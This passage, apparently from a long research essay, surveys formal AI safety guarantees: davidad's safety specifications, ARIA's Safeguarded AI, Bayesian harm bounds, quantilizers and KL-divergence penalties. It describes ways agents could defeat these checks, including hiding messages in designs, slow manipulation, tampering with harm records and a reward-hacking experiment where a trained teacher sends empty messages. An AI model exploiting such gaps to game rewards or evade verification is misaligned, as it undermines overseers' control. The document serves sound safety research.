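Noise also damages hearing gradually, so a safe level depends on how long people listen. Similarly, what Q must rule out depends on how long it has to hold. It only has to hold until researchers solve a more ambitious form of alignment, but estimates of that period range from a few weeks to the "number of decades" in the original post. Rules that have to last thirty years must cover gradual disempowerment, which rules for a few weeks can leave out.

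The event "some score has fallen far below 0" is a covering predicate for existential catastrophe, meaning that any existential catastrophe would make it true. But people somewhere run out of water every day, so the event has precedents, and a complexity-bounded guarantee would cover it only if it were unprecedented. A safety specification applies regardless of precedents, but somebody has to write it. For an initial period in which the AI builds large-scale infrastructure, davidad would score only the difference the AI's actions make, so that existing droughts don't count against it.

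He hopes that the best formal version of Q will be "shockingly compact". He concedes that people judge formal statements poorly even when they are only a few hundred lines long, and suggests reviewing Q the way programmers review software. He says at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code. Three hundred lines of 40 characters come to about 96,000 bits, far more than the Golden Handcuffs agent could cover in a realistic lifetime. For a specification, that length mainly means more time spent on review.

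### Boundaries around people and groups

Work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries was the main reason for davidad's optimism. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin, and an organisation has locks and passwords. One way to formalise this is a Markov blanket, a set of variables B that separates an inside I from an outside O:

> P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B)

Suppose we knew everything that reached a woman's senses and body, and everything she did. If those variables form a Markov blanket, we could learn nothing more about her thoughts by studying the street outside. A group can have this kind of boundary too. Q might then forbid the AI to break through any such boundary.

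The equation does not distinguish violations from other crossings. Food, conversation and bullets all cross a person's boundary, and a surgeon cuts through it. Consent distinguishes the surgeon from an attacker, but a rule about consent needs a longer description than a rule about skin. Boundary rules also miss harms that develop inside the boundary. They might protect people from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer.

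Slow manipulation is a hard case because it works through messages that the person has agreed to read or hear. Davidad has suggested that, until researchers solve the ambitious form of alignment, the most capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. Such a system could design a power grid but could not chat with the engineers. This much broader rule covers slow manipulation by conversation without anyone having to recognise it, but it also forbids conversation itself, which is one of the main things people want from AI.

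### Guaranteed Safe AI

Davidad, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out a wider framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a world-model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks whether the AI system satisfies the specification according to the world-model.

Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide this evidence of safety themselves.

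In davidad's proposal, deontic sufficiency is a hypothesis about the specification, and the world-model and the verifier need hypotheses of their own. Scientists would have to train a world-model that is accurate about the dynamics that matter and that people understand as well as they understand existing science. It would contain a set of probability distributions, and a plan would have to be safe under all of them, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent judges a plan by the worst world-model it considers plausible. The verifier could use untrusted AI to search for proofs, provided that the AI's suggestions affected only how much computation the check took and never its correctness.

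He expected that if any of the hypotheses failed, people would find out before deployment, and the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for the verifier, because a missing proof is obvious, but less convincing for Q, because if Q omits a danger, the proof still succeeds and nothing in it reveals the omission. The plan includes AI services that search for trajectories that satisfy the current rules but that people would strongly disapprove of. These services could find many gaps in the rules, as long as people recognise a bad trajectory when they see one. But a thirty-year trajectory in which each firm automates for sensible reasons might not look bad at any point.

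A proof can also fail because the world-model is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show a world-model is safe to plan with. Errors in its observations, memory or evaluation of plans can still lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that can also be analyzed formally, but presents this as a vision for future research.

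The main attempt to build the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Davidad was its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

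The plan has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says he cancelled the machine-learning strand because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director, and he is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for formal proof, and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This also makes it harder to imagine a rule against chatting with the most capable systems.

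The first applications will be in cybersecurity. One candidate is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems rely on. Verified software components, including some on a manned helicopter, have already withstood sustained attacks by testers. But a verified firewall wouldn't test the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, because its specification concerns network traffic and not the survival of humanity.

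Ammann observes that as proofs become easier to produce, people's trust shifts to the specifications and assumptions. She also asks whether institutions can adopt the technology without losing the ways people keep those institutions in line with human interests. This question is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment, and her programme assigns it to social scientists instead of trying to write it into a specification.

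### Rules that allow a bad world

A finite set of rules may allow a dystopia. Suppose AI systems run the whole economy until people forget how to run it, then stop all maintenance. Billions of people might die even though no system had broken through anyone's boundary. Defenders of the rules can reply that the systems would be breaking an agreement to provide support, or they can add a rule about resources. Q's guaranteed standard of living would cover this case, because the score would fall as soon as food ran short.

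But if the maintenance never stops, everyone could stay as rich as before and suffer no violence while people gradually lose any say in how society works. This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it can leave every score at 0. Designers could add a feature for human power, but Q would then need the long list of goals and the model of society that measuring power requires. Or they could rely on the time limit, which would help much more if it were weeks rather than decades.

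Another objection is that using a penalty to reduce a simple quantity, such as the complexity of a design, doesn't necessarily make a capable system safer. Davidad suggested that penalizing complex engineering designs would discourage a malicious system from hiding messages in irrelevant details, because a hidden message takes extra bits. But a system can also mislead people by leaving something out, which makes a design shorter. An extreme reduction might make the system safer, but probably only by preventing it from doing anything useful.

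This is a good objection to using complexity as a stand-in for manipulation. It is weaker against the decibel limit, because loud sound is what causes the damage. A simple limit can work if it restricts something the harm requires. For slow manipulation, the only such requirement anyone has found is having any contact with people.

Even respectable moral rules can lead to terrible outcomes. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro starts from the common view that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them. Any child will experience both pain and pleasure, so if the pleasure has to outweigh the pain by a very large factor, having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this might expect people to use it to help create 10^23 future people, and conclude that disabling the 10^10 now alive was the lesser wrong. If its rules forbade force,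 it might instead persuade a small group of leaders that humanity should stop having children.

Rules based on consent can lead to the same conclusion, because nobody consents to being born. Some other philosophers deny that more deaths are worse than fewer. One of their proposals is to choose which group to save by a lottery weighted by group size. In a choice between human extinction and the death of half of humanity, that lottery would pick extinction one time in three.

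Q is meant to include a rule against killing everyone, so davidad could reply that no argument about childbirth would override it. D'Alessandro doubts that adding absolute prohibitions is so simple. Almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that had to avoid any such chance could do almost nothing. Designers could allow risks below some threshold, but a threshold doesn't rank the actions that exceed it. An AI would need such a ranking if it had to choose between a thousand deaths and extinction.

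Davidad's features are numbers, so they can rank bad outcomes, but the ranking depends heavily on how designers combine them. In 2022, he suggested judging an AI guardian by the worst score of any citizen, counting both violated boundaries and missing resources. Suppose one citizen has already suffered a violation that scores −10. If everyone else then suffers the same violation, the worst score is still −10, so the guardian has no reason to prevent it. Adding up the scores would fix this, but enough trivial violations would then outweigh a murder.

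D'Alessandro thinks that libertarian rules, which protect each person's ownership of themselves, may avoid some of the problems with other moral theories. These rules closely resemble rules about boundaries, but they may let a monopolist buy the whole supply of something people need to live. That is much like absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so Q needs its minimum of resources as well as its boundaries.

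### Bounding the risk of each action

A verifier can check each action while the AI is running instead of approving an entire plan in advance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

They compare the method to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world. If nobody knows which member that is, the safe choice is to believe whoever predicts the most harm. Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method ranks them by their current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let H be harm, x the situation and proposed action, and D the data so far. If α is smaller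 than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every step,

> P(H | x, true theory, D) ≤ the highest P(H | x, τ, D) among the theories τ that remain.

Suppose the water agent wants to raise the pressure quickly, and harm means a burst main:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| The mains are sound | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| One old main is weak | 0.09 | 0.3 |
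| Many mains are weak | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average chance of a burst is about 3.7 per cent. With α = 0.05, the method keeps the first two theories and the bound is 30 per cent. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and the bound is 90 per cent. If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.2, the first bound would have just under a 75 per cent chance of holding and the second just under a 97.5 per cent chance. Designers therefore have to choose between a bound that is more likely to hold and one that is low enough to let the agent act.

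Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which an unusually high reward caused an explosion and ended the game. In 10,000 games, a very low α blocked almost every action, and an α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. Even a check that knew the true theory often failed if it allowed a 10 per cent risk per action. A game lasted up to 25 actions, and 25 such risks give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. Limiting each action's risk therefore doesn't prevent harm over a long series of actions, unless the limit is very low or H accounts for future harm.

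The bound also requires a specification of harm. Designers may write it in ordinary language and let different theories interpret it differently. They could also supply data about which outcomes were harmful, but Bengio and colleagues leave producing that data to future work. Either way, the complexity of the harm matters. If the prior halves with each added bit, a definition of manipulation that adds 1,000 bits to the true theory divides that theory's prior weight by 2^1,000. To keep the same guarantee, α has to shrink by the same factor, and the method may then keep theories that predict harm from almost anything.

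Theories can also differ on whether H means that harm has occurred or that somebody has recorded it. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both probably remain in the set, and the AI can avoid the first act of tampering with the records if the correct theory counts tampering as harm. But once the records are wrong, the correct theory mispredicts them and loses weight. Slow manipulation could cause this early on, because a manipulated user may report that everything is fine.

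### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues study an agent that has no such check and maximises an objective that only approximates what its designer wants. They define catastrophe by comparing the result with two baselines.

The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected result from a very capable agent whose objective contains no information about the designer's preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the whole world to increase that output. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between these two values.

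A catastrophe in this sense is any result that is far enough worse, by the designer's true preferences, than what the designer had before the agent arrived. It needn't kill anyone. Gradual disempowerment would count if the designer cared enough about human influence, even though nobody had written a test for it.

Theorem 1 is the lower bound, described earlier, on the information a safe objective must contain. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution and don't depend on which outcomes the agent can reach. The bound is 1/p times a term that depends on V and q. Here p is the attainability of the easiest outcome to bring about, and q is a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the term is 2.33 bits, so a p of one in a million gives the earlier figure of about 2.3 million bits.

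A toy case shows where the factor of a million comes from. Suppose there is an endless list of outcomes, and each has a one per cent chance of being safe. Each outcome also gets a random label between 1 and 1,000,000. After the designer has fixed the objective, one label is drawn, and the agent can reach only the outcomes with that label. It brings about the one that ranks highest under the objective.

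The designer is like someone writing an emergency manual with a page for each of a million possible situations. Each page names one outcome to aim for. An outcome picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being safe, and raising this to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits per page. Because the outcomes are independent, writing one page doesn't help with any other. A million pages therefore need at least 2.33 million bits, even though the agent will use only one page.

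In the toy case, a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. An incompetent agent does little damage, while a competent one reaches the top-ranked outcome on its page, which is usually unsafe if the designer has supplied too few bits.

The number in this example isn't prohibitive, since 2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures for their power-grid agent by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome. But the bound depends on how many bits it takes to identify some safe outcome, which may be far fewer. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, however long its full description is. The figure would reach a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) were safe.

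That may be true if an outcome is a raw record of sensor readings, because nearly all possible records are noise. But a short program can reject most of the noise, so the safe records share a pattern. The theorem's independence assumption rules out such patterns.

### Where the two positions meet

Theorem 2, the version with clusters of equally valuable outcomes, partly relaxes that assumption. The agent already knows the clusters, and the attainability p becomes the highest chance that a capable agent can end up anywhere in a given cluster. This matters a great deal for the bound:

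| Attainability p | Minimum information with V = 0.5 and q = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| one in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| one in a thousand | 2,330 bits |
| one in ten | 23 bits |
| almost certain | 2.33 bits |

If there is a broad safe region that the agent can nearly always reach, the bound is very small, only about 6.5 bits even with V = 0.99. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that keeping every score at 0 is feasible with high probability, which would mean that such a region exists.

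Marklund and colleagues doubt that clusters help much. They assume a world without chance in which similar outcomes are equally attainable. The agent can then reach either every outcome in a cluster or none of them, so a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome. It is plausible that nearly identical outcomes are equally attainable, but not that all the outcomes in a region like "everyone has drinking water" are. If a valve breaks in March, one exact sequence of readings for the year becomes impossible, but the city can still supply everyone in many other ways. In their example, a coding agent that does nothing leaves the utility with the service it already had, so the agent can nearly always reach a safe region.

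A low minimum means only that the theorem no longer rules out a short set of rules, not that such a set is enough. Theorem 2 also treats the clusters as known, so it counts only the bits needed to choose among them. Choosing one of a hundred known clusters takes 6.6 bits, but defining "nobody's boundaries are violated" may take billions. Davidad needs a region that is both easy to reach and short to describe, but the theorem deals only with whether it is easy to reach.

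A broad region is also more likely to contain worlds of different value. The region "everyone has water and intact boundaries" includes a world in which people govern themselves and one in which they have no influence at all. An agent that maximises some other objective within the region might choose the second. Designers can divide the region to exclude such worlds, but the remaining part takes longer to describe and may be harder to reach. The disagreement is mostly about whether a region can be broad enough to reach, narrow enough to exclude bad worlds and still simple enough to write down. Nobody has specified such a region for the whole world, although the decibel limit comes close for hearing.

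### Objectives the theorem doesn't cover

Theorem 1 applies only to objectives that score outcomes. It doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as one that rewards an agent for imitating people. It also doesn't cover some of davidad's proposals. For example, one proposal is to score only the difference that the AI's own actions make. That requires comparing the outcome with what would otherwise have happened, so the score doesn't depend on the outcome alone.

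To score an agent's actions, a designer has to know which steps are right, which isn't necessary when rewarding an outcome such as curing cancer. D'Alessandro's examples also show that rules about actions may recommend disaster, so an objective that the theorem doesn't cover isn't necessarily safe.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest three ways to keep updating the objective: the designer can comment on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. In the toy case, a designer who could wait until the world had drawn a label would have to write only one page of the manual, which would lower the minimum from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

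But the designer must be able to recognise a safe outcome when the agent asks. This may be easy for a power cut and hard for a policy whose effects take twenty years to appear. The designer's answers must also keep reflecting their original preferences. An adviser that gradually changes what its user wants may receive honest approval at every step, just as the music student might come to approve of watching television.

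The remaining exception is for agents with limited capability. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, applies to an agent that seeks a high score but is penalised for departing from a policy chosen without information. They prove that some objective and some strength of optimisation give a better expected result than the contemporary value, however few bits the objective may contain. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others in the true world. The proof shows that performance rises as the agent begins to optimise, but not how far it rises before further optimisation makes things worse.

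In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to an earlier one or by stopping training early. They then usually deploy the model without further training, so it may not be maximising any objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe.

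## Bounds that hold for any harm, described or not

Designers can limit the risk of a harm without having a test for it if they keep the agent close enough to a trusted policy. The trusted policy only has to be one that rarely causes the harm, such as the way a careful engineer runs the water network.

### Quantilizers

The simplest agent of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from a probability distribution γ over actions, such as the plans the engineer might choose for a day, each weighted by how likely she is to choose it. The agent ranks the plans by expected reward, keeps the top plans whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its weight. The agent is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the engineer to choose any given plan.

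Let c(a) be the expected harm from plan a, which can be any number that isn't negative, and let Q(a) be the chance that the quantilizer picks a. Then

> Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times the engineer's. If her plans have a one in a million chance of poisoning a district and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. The risk is that high if the poisonous plans are all in the top 1%, perhaps because skimping on treatment saves money.

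The proof works for any c, however long its description. For example, c could count patients who would have lived without a treatment, or uploads of software that might ever open the bypass valve, even if no test on the record can detect either. The bound also holds when similar but harmless actions are routine. The engineer may upload harmless programs every week, but if she has only a one in a million chance of uploading an unrestrained reward-maximiser, the quantilizer's chance of doing so is still at most one in 10,000. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that a quantilizer can therefore avoid handing its decisions to such a program even if doing so would earn more reward.

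No agent with the same guarantee can expect more reward than a quantilizer. If an agent made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the engineer does, the guarantee would fail for a harm that only this plan causes. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as this cap allows. An agent that always takes the plan with the best mix of reward and similarity to the engineer's habits has no such cap, because the engineer might almost never choose that plan.

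### Repeated choices and common harms

Suppose that every hour the engineer is equally likely to choose any of 100 settings, and that three particular settings in a row burst a main. Her chance of choosing them over the next three hours is one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always chooses the setting that looks best, so if each of the three looks best in its hour, the main is certain to burst. Each of the three choices has multiplied the risk by 100. Over T separate choices, the risk can grow by a factor of q^(−T), which exceeds a million after 20 choices even with q = 0.5.

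If the harm in each hour depended only on that hour's action, the expected total would still grow by at most 1/q. But slow manipulation doesn't fit this assumption.

If the agent draws a whole year's plan at once from the best hundredth, the factor stays at 100 for the year, but the agent hardly improves on the engineer. Suppose the hourly savings are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1. Choosing separately each hour would save an average of $2.67 an hour more than the engineer, but choosing once for the year would save only about 3 cents an hour more.

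The bound is also uninformative about harms that the engineer often causes herself. If she causes a harm half the time and q is 0.01, the bound on its probability is 50, but no probability can exceed 1. With this q, the bound is uninformative for any harm she causes at least 1% of the time. The post *when to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. That is reasonable for untreated water, but less so for habits whose harm takes decades to appear.

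A limit on harm doesn't preserve benefits that the reward leaves out. Suppose 99 of the engineer's 100 equally likely plans each do one unit of good that nobody records, and the other does 99 units of harm. Her average effect is zero. If the harmful plan has the highest recorded reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it every time. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that if the unrecorded effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee on overall performance.

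Carey also tested approximate quantilizers, trained on recordings of human players, in three simulated tasks. In a pinball game, an agent could cheat by trapping the ball between two bumpers and scoring indefinitely. Agents trained only for reward found ways to cheat in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. There were only 380 recorded pinball games, so the best 1% would be about four.

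Designers also have to choose how much departure to allow. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a cap on the probability ratio using recorded losses from the safe policy's actions, reweighted by how much more likely the new policy would make each action. The method starts with a strict cap and loosens it as long as the estimated risk, plus a margin for limited data, stays within the user's tolerance. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate caution improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. But the method depends on somebody measuring the loss, so the data could show that a cap of 50 is safe for burst mains while an unmeasured harm could still become up to 50 times as likely.

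### Learning the trusted policy from a person

The engineer couldn't write down the probabilities in γ, so an agent has to learn them by watching her. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that learns this way while acting in a world that never resets.

The imitator considers many models of how the engineer behaves and selects the plausible ones. Its selection rule, which uses a share α, is the same one Bengio and colleagues later used for theories of harm. Suppose two models remain. One gives a quick rise in pressure a 10 per cent chance and a slow rise 90 per cent, and the other gives them 40 and 60 per cent. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, so it chooses the quick rise 10 per cent of the time and the slow rise 60 per cent. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases, it asks the engineer to choose.

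If the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the person it imitates would. Asking her adds at most 30 per cent of her own probability for each action, so no action becomes more than 1.3 times as likely as if she always acted herself. These factors still multiply across steps, but they approach 1 as the models come to agree and the imitator asks less often.

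In a toy example, an imitator chooses restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the human agent. In 20 runs of roughly 12,300 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of any event within a fixed number of steps, however complex the event. If the event is unlikely enough when the engineer acts throughout, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts, as long as the true model stays in the set. An event she would never cause also has zero probability when the imitator acts.

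For other events, the bound is very weak. Suppose there are two actions, the true model has a prior weight of one half, and α is small enough that the true model stays in the set with 99 per cent probability. The bound is then informative over 100 steps only if the event has a probability below roughly 10^(−9,200) under the engineer. The imitator in the travel agency did far better than the theorems guarantee, so the bound is probably very loose.

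The proof also assumes that the imitator's class of models includes the engineer's exact policy, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Choosing α requires estimating that policy's prior weight, and they can offer no general guidance on how to do so.

### Penalties for departing from a learned model

An imitator is at best about as good as the person it copies. To get better performance, developers often train an agent for reward and penalise it for departing from a trusted policy. For language models, they usually measure the departure from a base model, which they trained only to predict text. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

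> KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log (π(a)/τ(a)),

where π is the agent's policy and τ the trusted one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the trusted policy never takes some action, any chance of the agent taking it makes the divergence infinite.

A limit on the KL divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's cap on the probability ratio, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio and so allows a large ratio for a few actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most 4.6 nats and can raise a risk of one in a million to one in 10,000. Another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats can raise that risk to 38 per cent.

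Other measures can be worse, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could take the highest-scoring action with a probability of one per cent, even if the engineer would never take it.

A more serious problem arises when developers have only a model that has learned to predict the trusted policy, not the policy itself. Suppose the engineer never opens the bypass valve, but the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to opening it. An agent that opens the valve with this probability has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineer.

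*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that this gap can be exploited in situations that are new and simple to describe. The proof gives every model of the engineer a twin, like the twins of world-models in the safety proofs. The twin differs only after an event E first happens, when it starts to follow a nearly optimal plan for the agent's reward. Until then, a Bayesian predictor that mixes all these models must keep some probability on the twins. In bits, the total divergence of an agent that switches to the plan after E is at most

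> K(E) + K(U) + K(vξ) + d.

Here K(U) is the complexity of the reward function, which is small if the function just adds up the rewards the agent receives, and d is a small constant. To search for the plan, the program also needs the number vξ, the product of the value v that the plan must exceed and the probability ξ that the predictor gave to the history so far. Adjusting v can make this number simpler. The bound doesn't depend on how long the plan lasts or how safe the engineer is.

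The safety proofs use their twins for the opposite purpose. A Golden Handcuffs agent avoids simple new events because the world might turn bad after them, and the simpler the event, the stronger this protection is. Simpler events weaken the protection from a divergence penalty, because the model assigns some probability to the engineer turning ruthless after such an event, and the agent can exploit this.

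More training data barely helps. The complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows over time, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The budget that designers could safely allow grows just as slowly.

### The silent teacher

The same paper includes an experiment that used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model released in 2023, as the base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. The agent received a higher reward when another model judged the student's replies to be more positive. Training limited the agent's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

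The agents with 20 nats learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long exchange of empty messages earned a high total reward. The agents used most of their nats near the start to make the conversation go silent, and continuing the pattern then took very few. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more messages. The agents with 10 nats tried the same thing with moderate success.

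GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained base model's teaching in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85 per cent with the 10-nat agents. In longer conversations, the 20-nat agents sent a larger share of empty messages, although their average divergence per token was smaller. A low penalty per token can therefore be misleading, because an agent only has to incur a penalty once to change its behaviour for the rest of the conversation.

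A policy of complete silence can diverge from the base model by only 10 nats if the base model gives silence a probability of at least one in 22,000. It seems unlikely that real teachers respond to a worried student by repeatedly saying nothing that often. This suggests that the base model overestimated the probability of a simple behaviour that people rarely show, and that training amplified the mistake.

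The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem itself. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, which is probably too little to cover the terms for the event, the reward function and the search in the theorem's bound. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, whereas the theorem relies on a simple description of the optimal plan. The paper acknowledges that the base model and the training were both too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

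Its remedy is to measure the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed. If the true model stays in the set, the imitator's probability for each action is no higher than the engineer's. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the engineer, so limiting the former also limits the latter. How to approximate this imitator with a practical amount of computing remains an open question. A group of separately trained models might help, but the paper expresses reluctance to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the group covers all the plausible ways the person being imitated might behave.

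### The same harms under both kinds of guarantee

*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) uses pessimism to derive both a guarantee about unprecedented events and a bound for imitation. The table compares a complexity-bounded guarantee with a bound, such as a quantilizer's, that relies on a trusted policy.

| Harm | Complexity-bounded guarantee | Bound from a trusted policy |
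|---|---|---|
| Untreated water enters the mains for the first time | covered if the test is short enough | covered if the engineer almost never allows it |
| A new kind of poisoning that only a very long test can recognise | missed, unless a simple event covers it | covered if the engineer almost never causes it |
| A rare kind of accident that has happened before | weaker with each repeat | covered if the engineer almost never causes it |
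| Slow manipulation through ordinary messages | covered only with a short index of its growth | covered only if the limit applies to all the messages together and the trusted person rarely manipulates anyone |
| Managers hand one decision after another to AI | missed | missed |

The trusted-policy bound gives some protection against gradual disempowerment if people would cause very little of it by themselves. Suppose the managers of the 10,000 firms would together lower the share of wages in national income by 0.1 percentage points over ten years. Each firm now uses a quantilizer that draws a single ten-year plan. If no firm's effect depends on what the others do, the expected effects add up, and the expected total fall is at most 1/q times as large. With q = 0.5, that is at most 0.2 points. Unlike the complexity-bounded guarantee, this limit holds even if no single agent takes a decisive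 step.

With q = 0.01, however, the limit is 10 points, enough to cut wages from 60 to 50 per cent of national income. Competition makes the problem worse, because the more firms automate, the more automation the trusted policy itself recommends.

Even perfect imitation could disempower people. The event bound of Cohen and colleagues assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator takes it. It also covers only events defined by actions and observations, not by who chose the actions, which is what matters in gradual disempowerment. The event "the engineer has made no decision for a year" has probability zero while she runs the network. As the imitator asks her less and less often, the event eventually becomes almost certain, even if every valve opens at the same times as before.

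### Combining the two

An agent could stay within a cap on departures from the engineer's policy and also hand control to her before any simple unprecedented event. The cap would limit the risk of complex new harms that she rarely causes, and the handovers would stop the agent from being the first to cause a simple harm. Neither would do much to prevent harms that she often causes, because the cap allows the agent to act as she does and she could set the precedent herself.

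The combination might help more with the failure of learned models. That failure depends on a simple unprecedented event, and a Golden Handcuffs agent hands over control when such an event occurs. If the engineer then behaves as usual, her actions are evidence against the twin that turns ruthless at once. Twins that wait another n steps would remain, but describing the delay takes about log n more bits, so following them would bring a larger penalty.

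This would require the handovers to cover every event simple enough for the agent to exploit within its divergence budget. Under the assumptions of the earlier table of waiting times, a lifetime budget of 20 nats, or 29 bits, would require the engineer to run the network for about five months before the agent could act for itself. For 100 bits, the wait would be about 2 × 10^23 hours. A real agent would probably need a new budget for every task, and these would soon add up to more than 100 bits. Ebtekar and Cohen analyse an agent that maximises reward freely between handovers, so their proofs don't cover one that also has a cap or a penalty.

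To prevent gradual disempowerment, the cap would still need a trusted policy that doesn't itself disempower people. A firm could base that policy on records of how its managers worked before they had AI. Those managers never let an AI system make their decisions, so the cap would block such handovers, but it would also tie the firm to habits that may no longer suit its market. A better policy would adapt to new conditions and refuse to delegate beyond some point, but choosing that point would again require a description of disempowerment.
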